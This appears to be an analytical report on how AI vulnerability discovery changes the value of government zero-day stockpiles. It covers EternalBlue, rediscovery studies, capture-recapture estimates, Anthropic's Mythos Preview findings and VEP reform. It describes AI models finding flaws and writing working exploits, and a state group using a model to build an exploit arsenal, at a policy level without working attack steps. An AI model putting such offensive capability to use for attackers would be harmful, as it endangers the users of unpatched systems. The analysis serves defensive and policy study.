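The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016, with 15 NSA exploits for firewalls made by Cisco, Juniper, Fortinet and the Chinese company TopSec. Several relied on zero-days. Fortune (2016) reported that investigators had come to suspect an NSA operative of leaving the tools on a remote computer by mistake. According to press reports that Healey cites, the NSA had known for three years that the tools were compromised. It had not warned Cisco but had watched for signs of anyone else using them and had seen none.

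The agency handled the Windows tools differently. In January 2017 the Shadow Brokers published a list of what they had. At some point the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft postponed its February security updates, and Computerworld reported that several experts took this as a sign that it needed more time for this fix. On 14 March Microsoft patched the flaws behind EternalBlue and three related exploits. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) pointed out that Microsoft normally credits whoever reports a flaw but named nobody this time.

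The Shadow Brokers released 12 Windows exploits, including EternalBlue, on 14 April. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch became available, ransomware called WannaCry began infecting computers around the world, using EternalBlue to spread from machine to machine. It infected more than 300,000 computers, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*.

Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Schneier (2017), in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, also wanted stricter rules, but thought the NSA's warning had prevented a far worse disaster. He is probably right about the warning, since without it every Windows computer would have been exposed in April. But he credits the VEP, and it is hard to see what the process contributed, because the NSA warned Microsoft after losing control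 of the tool, when there was little point in keeping quiet. At that time, a decision to keep a flaw secret was final unless someone chose to reopen it. Under the yearly review in the 2017 charter, which was issued six months after WannaCry, the agency would have had to defend its decision several times.

### How far ahead the tools were

On the day of the leak, outsiders overestimated the NSA's lead. Many thought the Windows exploits included working zero-days, partly because researchers had tested them on machines without the March patches, as Fortune (2017) explained the next day. Microsoft's list showed that it had already fixed most of the flaws, some of them long before. Wccftech's *The NSA Effect* dates one fix to September 2010, and Microsoft had dealt with another before it released Windows Vista.

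An exploit for a flaw fixed in 2010 may still have been years ahead when the NSA wrote it. EternalBlue gives a better idea of the lead, because Microsoft fixed the flaw only after the NSA's warning, more than five years after the agency had it. The firewall exploits dated from 2013, and nobody had publicly reported their zero-days by August 2016. On these particular flaws, then, the agency was three to five years ahead of anything public. It may have been much less far ahead in general skill, since these are the flaws that outsiders happened to miss. (Others may also have found some of them and kept quiet, a possibility that studies of rediscovery try to measure.)

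Outsiders could use the exploits almost at once. Researchers had them running within a day, and criminals used leaked exploits to build a cryptocurrency botnet before WannaCry, which came 28 days after the release. State hackers from North Korea, Russia and later China also adopted EternalBlue, according to a report that Task & Purpose republished. Understanding the rest of the material took longer. The Hacker News did not report until March 2018 that Hungarian researchers had found tools in the leak for tracking other countries' hackers.

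The episode is a rough precedent for AI uplift, because attackers who could not have built EternalBlue suddenly had it. Within a month they did great harm, mostly to people who hadn't installed an available patch. But they did not become as capable as the NSA, which still had its operators, its knowledge of targets and whatever tools the thieves had missed.

### The size of the stockpile

Nobody outside government knows how many undisclosed vulnerabilities and exploits the United States keeps for use. Schneier (2016), in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, treated the first leak as proof that official denials of a stockpile were false. Healey thought a few firewall flaws were poor evidence of a hoard. He reasoned that even if the leaked cache held only 2% of the NSA's zero-days, the total would be about 100. He estimated that the government had kept dozens of zero-days a year before 2014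 and fewer than ten a year since, and that the stockpile was probably in the dozens.

That estimate depends heavily on how long a vulnerability stays secret. If additions and losses are steady, then:

**stockpile = additions per year × average years each one lasts**

Healey assumed that half of all unused zero-days become useless within about a year, which means an average life of 1.4 years. With 30 additions a year, the stockpile would hold about 43. But Zetter cites a 2017 RAND study of one seller's vulnerabilities, which generally lasted seven years or more. With a seven-year life, the stockpile would hold 210. Exploits that an agency uses often will probably not last that long, since each use gives someone a chance to notice them.

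The 2023 figures are a limited check on the low end. If the government had kept only two vulnerabilities a year, as in the 2016 leak, and they lasted 1.4 years on average, it would have held about three at any time. Yet in 2023 it disclosed ten that it had withheld in earlier years. It must have kept more than two a year, kept them longer than Healey assumed, or still had some from before 2014.

Even a correct total under Healey's definition would leave out a lot, because he did not count exploits for N-days, or flaws in battlefield systems or in products that Americans and their allies don't use. No published figure covers what agencies have bought under non-disclosure agreements. Other countries are even harder to assess. Healey quotes an estimate that perhaps 30 were acquiring offensive cyber capabilities in 2016, but apart from the United States, he found a published count only for Britain.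 Britain's GCHQ said it had disclosed 20 vulnerabilities in the first four months of that year, but did not say how many it had kept.

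## How often secretly held vulnerabilities are found by others

Rediscovery, also called a collision, occurs when a second party independently finds a vulnerability that someone already holds. Officials who want to keep a flaw secret have to estimate how likely this is, and estimates of a stockpile's size depend on it too. Rediscovery also affects how much an agency's knowledge can add to judging how much AI helps hackers, because if outsiders regularly find the same flaws, the agency's holdings are less exclusive than their secrecy suggests.

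Two teams published measurements in 2017. People usually cite one as showing that outsiders find about 6% of a secret collection of vulnerabilities in a year, and the other as showing 15% to 20%. Both figures need correcting, and the corrected figures are much closer together.

### RAND's 207 exploits

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, analysed 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, collected by a private research group they called BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so its collection is probably as close to an agency's as outsiders have been able to study.

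By March 2016, others had publicly disclosed the flaws behind 75 of the exploits, usually through an official security patch. BUSBY had disclosed eight more itself, and 66 were still secret. Another 13 affected products that nobody maintained any longer, and 21 had stopped working on new versions because programmers had rewritten the code for reasons unrelated to the flaw. The status of the last 24 was uncertain. Exploit developers told RAND that they lose most of their exploits to such rewriting, but BUSBY's records suggest that rediscovery is the more common cause.

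Ablon and Bogart estimated lifetimes from 127 exploits that had a recorded discovery date and were either still secret or made public by others. They used survival analysis, a method common in medical research, which counts the years a still-secret exploit has lasted so far. Averaging only the exploits that had become public would have underestimated the lifetime, because the longest-lasting ones were still secret when the study ended. The estimated average was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter of the exploits were public within about 18 months and half within about five years, so Zetter's summary that they generally lasted seven years or more overstates their typical lifetime.

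The report's other headline finding is that others discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year.

### Three yearly rates from the same data

Let λ be the yearly hazard, meaning the rate at which others find flaws that are still secret. If λ is constant, the share still secret after t years is:

**e^(−λt)**

The average life is then 1/λ. Ablon and Bogart estimated λ at 0.145, which gives the average of 6.9 years but also a loss of 1 − e^(−0.145), or 13.5%, in a year. A yearly loss of 5.76% (the unrounded figure) would need a λ of about 0.059, and the average exploit would last almost 17 years. The two headline findings therefore can't both describe the same exploits in the same way.

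The 6.9-year figure and the 5.76% discovery rate are based on different sets of exploits. The 6.9-year figure covers the 127 exploits that others had found or still could find. The 5.76% rate covers a wider set of 192, which also includes exploits for abandoned products, exploits that code rewrites had broken, and exploits of uncertain status. These extra exploits count towards the size of the stockpile but never towards the discoveries, so they lower the rate.

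Ablon and Bogart also calculated the 5.76% differently. They went through the collection year by year, removed the exploits that had died, and took the median of the yearly death rates. These rates varied a lot, and the median doesn't reflect how bad the worst years were. When they used 30-day periods, the median was zero because no exploits died in most of them. Over the 14 years, 40% of the exploits died, although the counts only reach that figure if they include the eight that BUSBY itself disclosed.

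The report's appendix also gives the chance that a new exploit will become public in its first year, which matters to an agency that has just found a flaw. Of the 127 exploits, 26 became public in their first year, or about 21% after allowing for those that RAND could not follow for a full year. Only about 10% of those that remained became public in the second year.

A constant hazard rate therefore understates the early losses. Perhaps some flaws are easier to find, so they are found first and the harder ones remain. The sample is too small to be sure, and Ablon and Bogart thought a constant rate fitted the data well enough.

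BUSBY also held back 20 to 30 exploits because of current operations. Most of those were presumably still secret, so leaving them out probably makes the lifetimes look shorter than they were.

Hanno Böck, on the blog hboeck, raises a more basic objection to the word "discovered", pointing out that nobody could know what share of the flaws outsiders had found without seeing every secret collection. RAND could only see which flaws became public. If a Chinese or Russian team had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, the study would have counted it as still secret.

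### Duplicate reports to software makers

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris used records of flaws reported to the makers of four open-source products: the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two parties had reported it independently.

The 15% to 20% comes from the first version of their paper, published in July 2017, which Naked Security reported covered more than 4,300 vulnerabilities. They then found that many of the apparent duplicates in Chrome's records were not rediscoveries. In some cases Google's automated testing system had reported the same flaw twice, and in others one person had sent several reports. They checked the duplicates by hand and published a revision in October.

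| Software | Vulnerabilities | Reported by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The July version also suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be rediscoveries of flaws held by the US government. Herr and colleagues removed this from the revision because nobody outside government knows how the flaws it holds differ from everyone else's.

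The OpenSSL figure is probably too low. Two parties found Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, but the project credits only one of them in its records, so the count omits the best-known rediscovery.

Herr and colleagues sometimes describe their rates as yearly, but the records can't really support that. A second report is likely only until the patch comes out, because later reports earn little credit or money. Within a month of the first report, 6.9% of Chrome's flaws had received a second one. At a constant hazard, 58% would receive one within a year. The true figure for unpatched flaws is presumably lower, because people find the easy ones again early, but this can't be checked because browser flaws aren't left unpatched for a year.

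### Why the two studies differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing the wrong numbers. RAND's first-year loss of 21% is close to the Android rate and about twice Chrome's, but it covers a full year, while the Android and Chrome rates mostly cover the time before a patch. A 21% annual loss, spread evenly, is about 6% in three months. The three-month rediscovery rates were 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, so some of the difference remains unexplained.

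Some of the difference between the two studies' results probably comes from who was looking for flaws. In the study by Herr and colleagues, both finders were people or companies willing to report flaws, and many used similar automated tools. RAND compared the flaws BUSBY found with those the public found later. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers may look for different flaws than bug hunters do, or may read code by hand while bug hunters rely on automated testing. Either would reduce the overlap.

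The two datasets also differ in which flaws they include. Herr and colleagues could only include flaws that someone had already reported, which excludes any that are too hard for the reporting public to find. BUSBY's flaws were ones that a skilled team had thought worth turning into an exploit. Severity may matter too. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties, gave Herr and colleagues figures showing duplicates for 16.9% of its most serious flaws but 28.1% of the next most serious. If agencies mostly keep serious flaws, rates for ordinary bugs will overstate how often others find the agencies' flaws.

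The software also differed. Herr and colleagues studied only open-source products, whose code anyone can read, while about 60% of BUSBY's exploits were for closed-source software, much of it from Microsoft. This may not be a good explanation, though, since RAND found almost identical survival for open- and closed-source exploits.

Neither study measures how often a rival state secretly finds the same flaw, which is the kind of collision that matters most to an agency. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about RAND's figures. The overlap between two states could be higher than either study suggests, because their teams want similar flaws and may search in similar ways. It could also be lower, because a team that already has a few good exploits for a product has little reason to look for more.

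The Shadow Brokers leak offers a small direct test. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had used one of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak in attacks before it happened. That is 20%, but with only five cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

An agency can better estimate how often others find the vulnerabilities it holds, because it can check them against every new patch and every attack it observes. It still can't see a rival's unused exploits unless its spies get hold of them.

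### Sparse or dense

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005), Eric Rescorla doubted that finding and fixing vulnerabilities did much good in the long run. If a program has thousands of flaws, an attacker will probably find a different one from the one just fixed. Andy Ozment replied with evidence from Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004, which credited more than one finder for just under 8% of the flaws, according to Herr and colleagues. Fixing a flaw must therefore sometimes take it away from an attacker who has found it or soon will.

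By 2014 the argument was about government stockpiles. Ablon and Bogart report that the security analyst Dan Geer thought vulnerabilities were sparse enough for the US government to corner the market in them. Schneier thought they were so plentiful that two countries were unlikely to hold the same ones. (Three years later he co-wrote the paper that found more rediscovery than earlier studies had.) Ozment and his colleague Schechter had measured the density of reported vulnerabilities in one operating system, OpenBSD, and found at most 33 per million lines of code. That figure leaves out unreported vulnerabilities, which are the ones in dispute.

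A low collision rate is also inconclusive. Ablon and Bogart note that two teams will rarely find the same flaws if flaws are plentiful, but also if they are few and very hard to find. In a program with thousands of flaws, an AI model could find hundreds without finding any of the few an agency holds. If the program has only 20, all hard to find, a model good enough to find most of them will find most of the agency's too.

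### Estimating the total from the overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, works in principle for vulnerabilities. Suppose that one team finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m of these are the same. If all N flaws are equally easy to find and the teams work independently, the second team should find the same share of the first team's flaws as of all the flaws. So m/n₁ is about n₂/N, which gives:

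**N ≈ n₁n₂/m**

In an invented example, one team finds 200 flaws, another finds 100, and five flaws are on both lists. The estimated total is 200 × 100 / 5, or 4,000 flaws. This estimate is very rough because an overlap of five depends a lot on luck, so the total could plausibly be from 1,700 to 12,000.

Luck is a smaller problem than both teams searching the same part of the program. Suppose the program has 4,000 flaws, but both teams search only the quarter of the code that handles web pages and images, which contains 1,000 of them. They again find 200 and 100. They should have about 20 in common (200 × 100 / 1,000), so the formula gives a total of 1,000. This leaves out the 3,000 flaws in the code that neither team searched.

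Two teams with the same tools or the same training will produce this error even if they search all the code, because they tend to find the same easy flaws. Teams that deliberately search different parts of the code produce the opposite error. If the teams find no flaws in common, the formula divides by zero.

If two bug hunters find many of the same flaws, that is therefore weak evidence that a program is running out of them, because the two may just think alike. An agency that searches differently could know of many other flaws in the program that neither hunter is close to finding.

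### Duplicate finds by AI

Since early 2026, open-source developers have complained that people using AI keep reporting the same flaws to them. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel. Tarreau said the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and five to ten a day by April 2026, most of them correct. Different people were also reporting the same bug every day, which he said had never happened before.

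Other maintainers also report duplicate findings. After someone on a public security mailing list suggested treating every flaw found with AI as already public, the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026) replied that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days it took to fix it. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that maybe a third of valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, were duplicates. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, has made similar complaints, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*. techyes' *Linus torvalds linux ai security bugs* quotes him blaming different people "finding the same things with the same tools".

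These are impressions rather than measurements, though they are unlikely to all be wrong about the direction. Bagnall's estimate of one third is well above the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because they cover different software and Bagnall's is not based on a careful count.

Duplicates can also be frequent even when any two searchers find few of the same flaws. Suppose each searcher independently has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw that someone else has reported. With 20 other searchers, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The kernel may be getting more duplicates mainly because AI has brought in many more searchers. Whatever the cause, an agency that holds a kernel flaw loses it as soon as one searcher reports it.

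*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a more controlled comparison by the security company Echo. Echo gave the same version of three widely used open-source projects to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 distinct potential flaws remained. One was found by all three models, 20 were found by exactly two, and each of the other 100 was found by only one.

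The overlap is greater than the article's title suggests. More than one model found 21 of the 121 flaws, or 17%, a higher share than Herr and colleagues found among human reports. The models made 143 finds between them (100 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 1), and 43 of those were of flaws that another model had also found. After a single round of searching, the holder of a typical find therefore faced an even higher chance, 30%, that at least one of the two rival models had found the same flaw.

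The capture-recapture formula gives a rough estimate of how many flaws the three models missed. If they found about equal numbers, each found 48 flaws and shared about eight with each of the others. That suggests a total of about 300 flaws, more than half of which no model found. The real total may be higher, because the models probably tend to find the same easy flaws. It may also be lower if some of the potential flaws aren't real, since false finds seldom match, which reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

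Echo compared different models, while most people sending reports to Linux presumably use a few popular ones. None of these sources measures how often two copies of the same model find the same flaws. Torvalds's complaint suggests that this happens a lot, but a maintainer can't tell from the reports how many people searched, which models they used or what they asked for.

Two runs of the same model won't find exactly the same flaws, because its answers vary from run to run. Suppose a program has ten easy flaws, each found in 90% of runs, and 90 hard ones, each found in 5% of runs. One run finds 13.5 flaws on average, and two runs have 8.3 in common. So a second person using the same model would find more than 60% of the flaws the first person found. Applying the capture-recapture formula to these two runs gives an estimate of 22 flaws in total, although the program has 100.

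In this invented example, a single run has a 5% chance of finding each hard flaw, so 20 runs would have a 64% chance. If two people each run the model once, the flaws they both find will mostly be easy ones, but a few dozen people running it will together find most of the hard ones too. The higher the success rate of a single run on hard flaws, the sooner that will happen.

A developer could measure the real rediscovery rate by running one model hundreds of times on the same code, with different prompts, and recording which confirmed flaws each run found. An agency could do the same with software in which it already knows of secret flaws, and count how many of those the model found.

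## How AI vulnerability discovery changes the value of a stockpile

Anthropic has come closest to running such an experiment at scale, although its goal was to get flaws fixed, not to measure rediscovery. Its models have been searching widely used software for about a year, and it publishes totals of the flaws they find. If the models find many of the flaws that agencies hold, a stockpile loses value faster than it used to. How much faster depends partly on whether anyone fixes those flaws.

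### What Mythos Preview found

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The examples the researchers could describe were old flaws in heavily examined code. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. In FFmpeg, which many services use to process video, it found a 16-year-old flaw that automated testing had missed, though the researchers doubted it would be easy to exploit. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD was much more serious. The model found it and wrote an exploit with no human help after the first request, and the exploit gives anyone on the internet full control of a server running the system's file-sharing service.

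The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Each copy of the model examined a different file, because otherwise many copies might have found the same flaw. This suggests that copies of one model tend to find the same flaws, but that a simple instruction can spread the copies out.

The model had less success against Linux. It found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did write exploits that give an ordinary user full control of a machine, and nearly a dozen of these combined two to four flaws. It also found flaws in closed-source browsers, operating systems and phone software, after reconstructing approximate source code from the finished programs.

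Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to the model to search their own software. Anthropic reported that they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and hardware (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Most of the flaws that partners find never appear in a public count.

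### Checking and fixing

Anthropic's own search of open-source software is easier to follow. Outside security firms try to reproduce a finding and then judge its severity. In April, their severity ratings exactly matched the model's in 89% of 198 reports. In May, a larger sample covered 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were in fact high or critical.

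Those percentages don't describe most of the reports maintainers received. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws on 22 May. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them without checking them first, at the maintainers' request. The table adds the November figures from KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of Anthropic's data.

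| Open-source search | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Some of the recent reports will lead to patches later, and Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers don't announce. But Anthropic also says that some maintainers asked it to slow down. In October, its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) still described human checking as the bottleneck. Even so, Ticong's *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (2026) reported that Claude found 493 security issues in 25 open-source projects that month, some of which led to fixes in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers securely.

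### The doubters

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, is the best-known sceptic. Resilient Cyber reported that after Mythos Preview searched curl's 178,000 lines of code, he concluded that its results were no more advanced than those of existing tools. KIberblick adds that the model labelled five findings as confirmed, but hours of checking left only one low-severity flaw. This is good evidence about curl, but curl is small and unusually well tested, so a poor result there doesn't negate the evidence from the FreeBSD exploit.

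VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, makes a broader attack in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It credits Anthropic with 442 entries in CVE, the standard public list of vulnerabilities, or about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers had used two of them. The curl project had rejected 19 of 34 later reports, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet judged the other nine.

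VulnCheck also counts only 217 fixes. KIberblick found that this figure covers findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's list, while maintainers had released patches for 629. But Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real covers only the 6,376 that outside firms checked, about 17% of the total. Anthropic also counts duplicates, and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix, as real.

Rival Security discovered that one celebrated find was already public. Carlini and colleagues had argued that finding a zero-day proves a model's skill because the model can't have memorised it. That is true of a real zero-day, but testers have to make sure that nobody has reported the flaw before, perhaps under another description. One such mistake is little evidence about the thousands of other findings, but it shows that even a developer with every reason to be careful can mistake a known flaw for a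 new one.

### What attackers did with the new flaws

*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) compares the flaws disclosed between January 2025 and August 2026 with those that attackers were known to have used. Markovic (2026) gives the main results in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. Monthly disclosures more than doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, but this was only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed.

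Zero-day exploitation rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. If the totals include zero-days, N-day exploitation rose from roughly two or three a month to between six and seven. The researchers thought attackers might be using AI to turn patches and announcements into exploits more quickly. Their figures don't establish what caused the increase, and they exclude undetected attacks, which probably include much of what the best agencies do.

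The flaws that AI finds also look more useful to attackers. Half of those the researchers identified as likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26% of the others. The researchers acknowledge that this may be because people point AI at important software. AI discoveries also carry no standard label, so the researchers certainly missed some.

Other counts differ on whether attackers exploit AI-discovered flaws more often than others. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws from the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the usual rate by VulnCheck's count. Securin's *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* gives a rate of 2.16%, about four times its figure for all flaws. But Securin's rate rests on four cases out of 185,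 so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 5.4%. VulnCheck's larger sample deserves more weight, at least until researchers agree on how to identify AI-discovered flaws.

### A stockpile of 100

Suppose an agency holds 100 secret vulnerabilities and adds no more. The table shows how many stay secret at three constant values of λ, the yearly hazard of discovery by others. A λ of 0.06 is close to RAND's lowest yearly rate, and 0.145 corresponds to RAND's average life of 6.9 years. The third value, 0.5, is invented to represent a world of mass AI scanning.

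| λ | Still secret after 1 year | After 5 years | Average life | New flaws needed each year to keep 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94 | 74 | 17 years | 6 |
| 0.145 | 87 | 48 | 7 years | 14 or 15 |
| 0.5 | 61 | 8 | 2 years | 50 |

The difference after one year looks manageable. After five years, an agency facing the highest rate has lost nearly everything it has not replaced.

A single λ for the whole stockpile can be misleading, however. Suppose that half of the 100 flaws are in browsers, with a λ of 1, and half are in industrial equipment, with a λ of 0.05. After a year 66 are still secret, and after five years 39 are, almost all in industrial equipment. Using the average λ of 0.525 would predict that only seven would still be secret after five years. AI scanning could therefore wipe out an agency's holdings in some products and barely affect the rest.

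Also, not every flaw that is found gets fixed. At a λ of 0.5, others find 39 of the 100 flaws in the first year. If one in eight of those gets a patch, as in Anthropic's November figures, about five stop working on updated machines. The other 34 still work, but the agency is no longer the only one that knows about them. Some of the finders will be defenders waiting for a patch, and some may be foreign intelligence services.

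### What moves the hazard

Mass scanning raises λ because it adds searchers. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. Anthropic's own list of findings may already show some rediscovery. VulnCheck reports that findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between 8 September and 2 November, and thinks other people found the flaws while the findings were pending. Anthropic updates the list in large batches, so the jump can't be used to estimate a yearly rate reliably.

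When defenders patch at scale, a stockpiled flaw is more likely to become useless once someone else finds it. The US government has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to collect vulnerability reports, reduce repeated scanning and tell defenders what to fix first (Inside Privacy, *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*). Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown, though they thought the clearinghouse could help organisations set priorities. The reports could also show the government whether other people have found the flaws it is keeping secret.

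Closed source lowers λ, but perhaps less than one would expect. RAND found that exploits for open- and closed-source software lasted about equally long, and AI models can now search compiled programs without the source code. Vendors can also scan their own code. Resilient Cyber reported that Microsoft's AI system found 16 new flaws in Windows' networking software, four of them critical. Hardware is probably a stronger barrier, since a searcher may need the physical device, and the device's owners may never install a fix.

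Chains of flaws are harder to judge. A flaw that is harmless alone may look too minor to report, so it can survive for years. But patching any one link usually breaks the chain. If an exploit needs three flaws and each has a λ of 0.2, each flaw has an 82% chance of lasting a year, but the chain has only a 55% chance. An agency with spare flaws could repair the chain by replacing the patched one.

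### Holding, replacing and using

Ofonagoro (2026) suggests in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that governments could run short of exploits. A shortage seems most likely for browsers, phones and cloud services, whose makers can afford to scan constantly for flaws and update their products quickly. An agency has less reason to save a flaw in these products for later. It may do better to use the flaw soon and rely on the access it gains, although more frequent use gives defenders more chances to notice.

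The agency can also use AI to find new vulnerabilities to replace those it loses. Uren (2026), in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model*, argues that the NSA and the military's Cyber Command need access to models from every American AI company, because nobody knows which company's model will be best next. Replacement should be easiest where code is plentiful and fixes are slow, as in much open-source software. It is harder where the maker checks its code with equally good models before release. The agency would still have to make its new exploits reliable.

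Attackers may not need a zero-day against organisations that are slow to patch. Xiao and colleagues found that AI shortens the work of turning a patch into an exploit. As defenders discover and patch more vulnerabilities, attackers therefore gain more usable N-days. States are interested in N-days too. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a North Korean group sent a model thousands of prompts to analyse vulnerabilities and check exploits, building an arsenal that would have been impractical to manage without AI.

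Stockpiling vulnerabilities still makes sense for industrial controllers, specialised military systems and products that no longer get updates. An agency may need access to these at short notice in a crisis, and a flaw that nobody will patch stays usable until then.

### Moving beyond the VEP

The Intercept's *Ex-White House Officials Criticize Vague Rules Around Disclosure of Hacking Tools* (2016) reported one set of complaints about the VEP, and the 2017 charter answered some of them by publishing the criteria and voting rules. Jason Healey, who had estimated the size of the US stockpile, and Michael Daniel, who had explained the process to the public in 2014, now want to go further. In *After the Flood* (2026), they argue that the coming flood of AI-discovered vulnerabilities requires changes to how the United States keeps flaws for offensive operations. They do not oppose such operations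 on principle, and point out that most governments conduct them to protect themselves, steal secrets or disrupt adversaries. They also recall that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to disclose them.

According to the 2016 leak, the White House reviewed about 100 vulnerabilities in a year. An agency with a good model could find that many in a few pieces of software, far more than a board of senior officials could discuss one by one. Reviewing withheld flaws once a year is also too infrequent if λ, the yearly rate at which others find the same flaws, is high. At a λ of 0.06, others find about 6% of the flaws between reviews, while at 0.5 they find 39%. At the higher rate, the board would have to review each flaw about every six weeks to keep that share at 6%.

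A defender of the present process could reply that disclosure has become less useful. Maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, so the agency would give up a working capability for a patch that might not come for months. The flaws most worth keeping may also be in equipment that few of these reports cover. The charter also already has a one-day rule for reconsidering a withheld flaw that others are exploiting.

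This is a good argument for keeping some flaws secret in rarely updated equipment, but a weak one for browsers and phones. The US government disclosed only 39 flaws in 2023, and a maintainer would have good reason to put a confirmed report from the NSA ahead of thousands of unchecked ones. The one-day rule helps only if the government notices the attack. A higher λ makes it more likely that a rival has the same flaw, and cheaper discovery makes the flaw easier to replace. Both are reasons to disclose more, at least where the maker can deliver a patch quickly.

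Changing the VEP would not clear the backlog of unfixed flaws. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for a coordinated national and international effort that includes software makers, infrastructure operators and emergency response organisations. That effort would address more of the problem than a new VEP voting rule would.

### Secret flaws as test items

An agency that scores a model by the share of its stockpiled flaws the model finds could badly underrate the model. Suppose the model finds only 5 of the agency's 50 secret flaws in a program, but also finds 200 that the agency had missed, and can exploit 60 of those. The low overlap means that the agency's flaws are fairly safe from this model, but the model could still be useful to an attacker, who needs only one way into the program.

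A high overlap is more informative. If a model found 40 of the 50 vulnerabilities within a week, the agency could hardly claim that it was still years ahead of others in finding them. Any remaining lead would have to come from exploit reliability, tradecraft and knowledge of targets.

The stockpile can still supply unseen test items, but they need replacing. At a λ of 0.5, about 30 of 50 items would still be secret after a year. Civilian testers can use newly disclosed flaws instead, and they now have far more to choose from. However, AI will have found a growing share of these flaws, so a test made from them will favour flaws that AI finds easily.

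Secret flaws that survive years of mass scanning have the opposite bias, because they are almost by definition the ones that current models miss. A current model would score badly on them however capable it was in general, but a later model that started finding them would have an ability earlier models lacked. The agency's test would contain fewer flaws but would be better at detecting that new ability.

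Outsiders would still have to trust the agency's account of the test. Carlini and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by publishing cryptographic fingerprints of their unreleased reports. A fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing useful about a document but lets anyone check later that the document has not changed. An agency could publish fingerprints of its test items before running a model, then release each item after the maker had patched the flaw, though some items might stay secret for decades. This would prove that the agency had not swapped the items, but not that it had graded the model fairly.

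## What exploit prices say about how hard hacking is

Agencies buy some of their exploits, and prices are one of the few clues outsiders have to how hard exploits are to make. If buyers pay millions for a way into an iPhone and tens of thousands for a way to gain privileges on Linux, the iPhone exploit is presumably harder to make. Prices might also show how much AI helps hackers, since a model that makes exploits easier to produce should lower their price. But prices also depend on things unrelated to difficulty, and most published prices come from advertisements.

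### How an exploit gets sold

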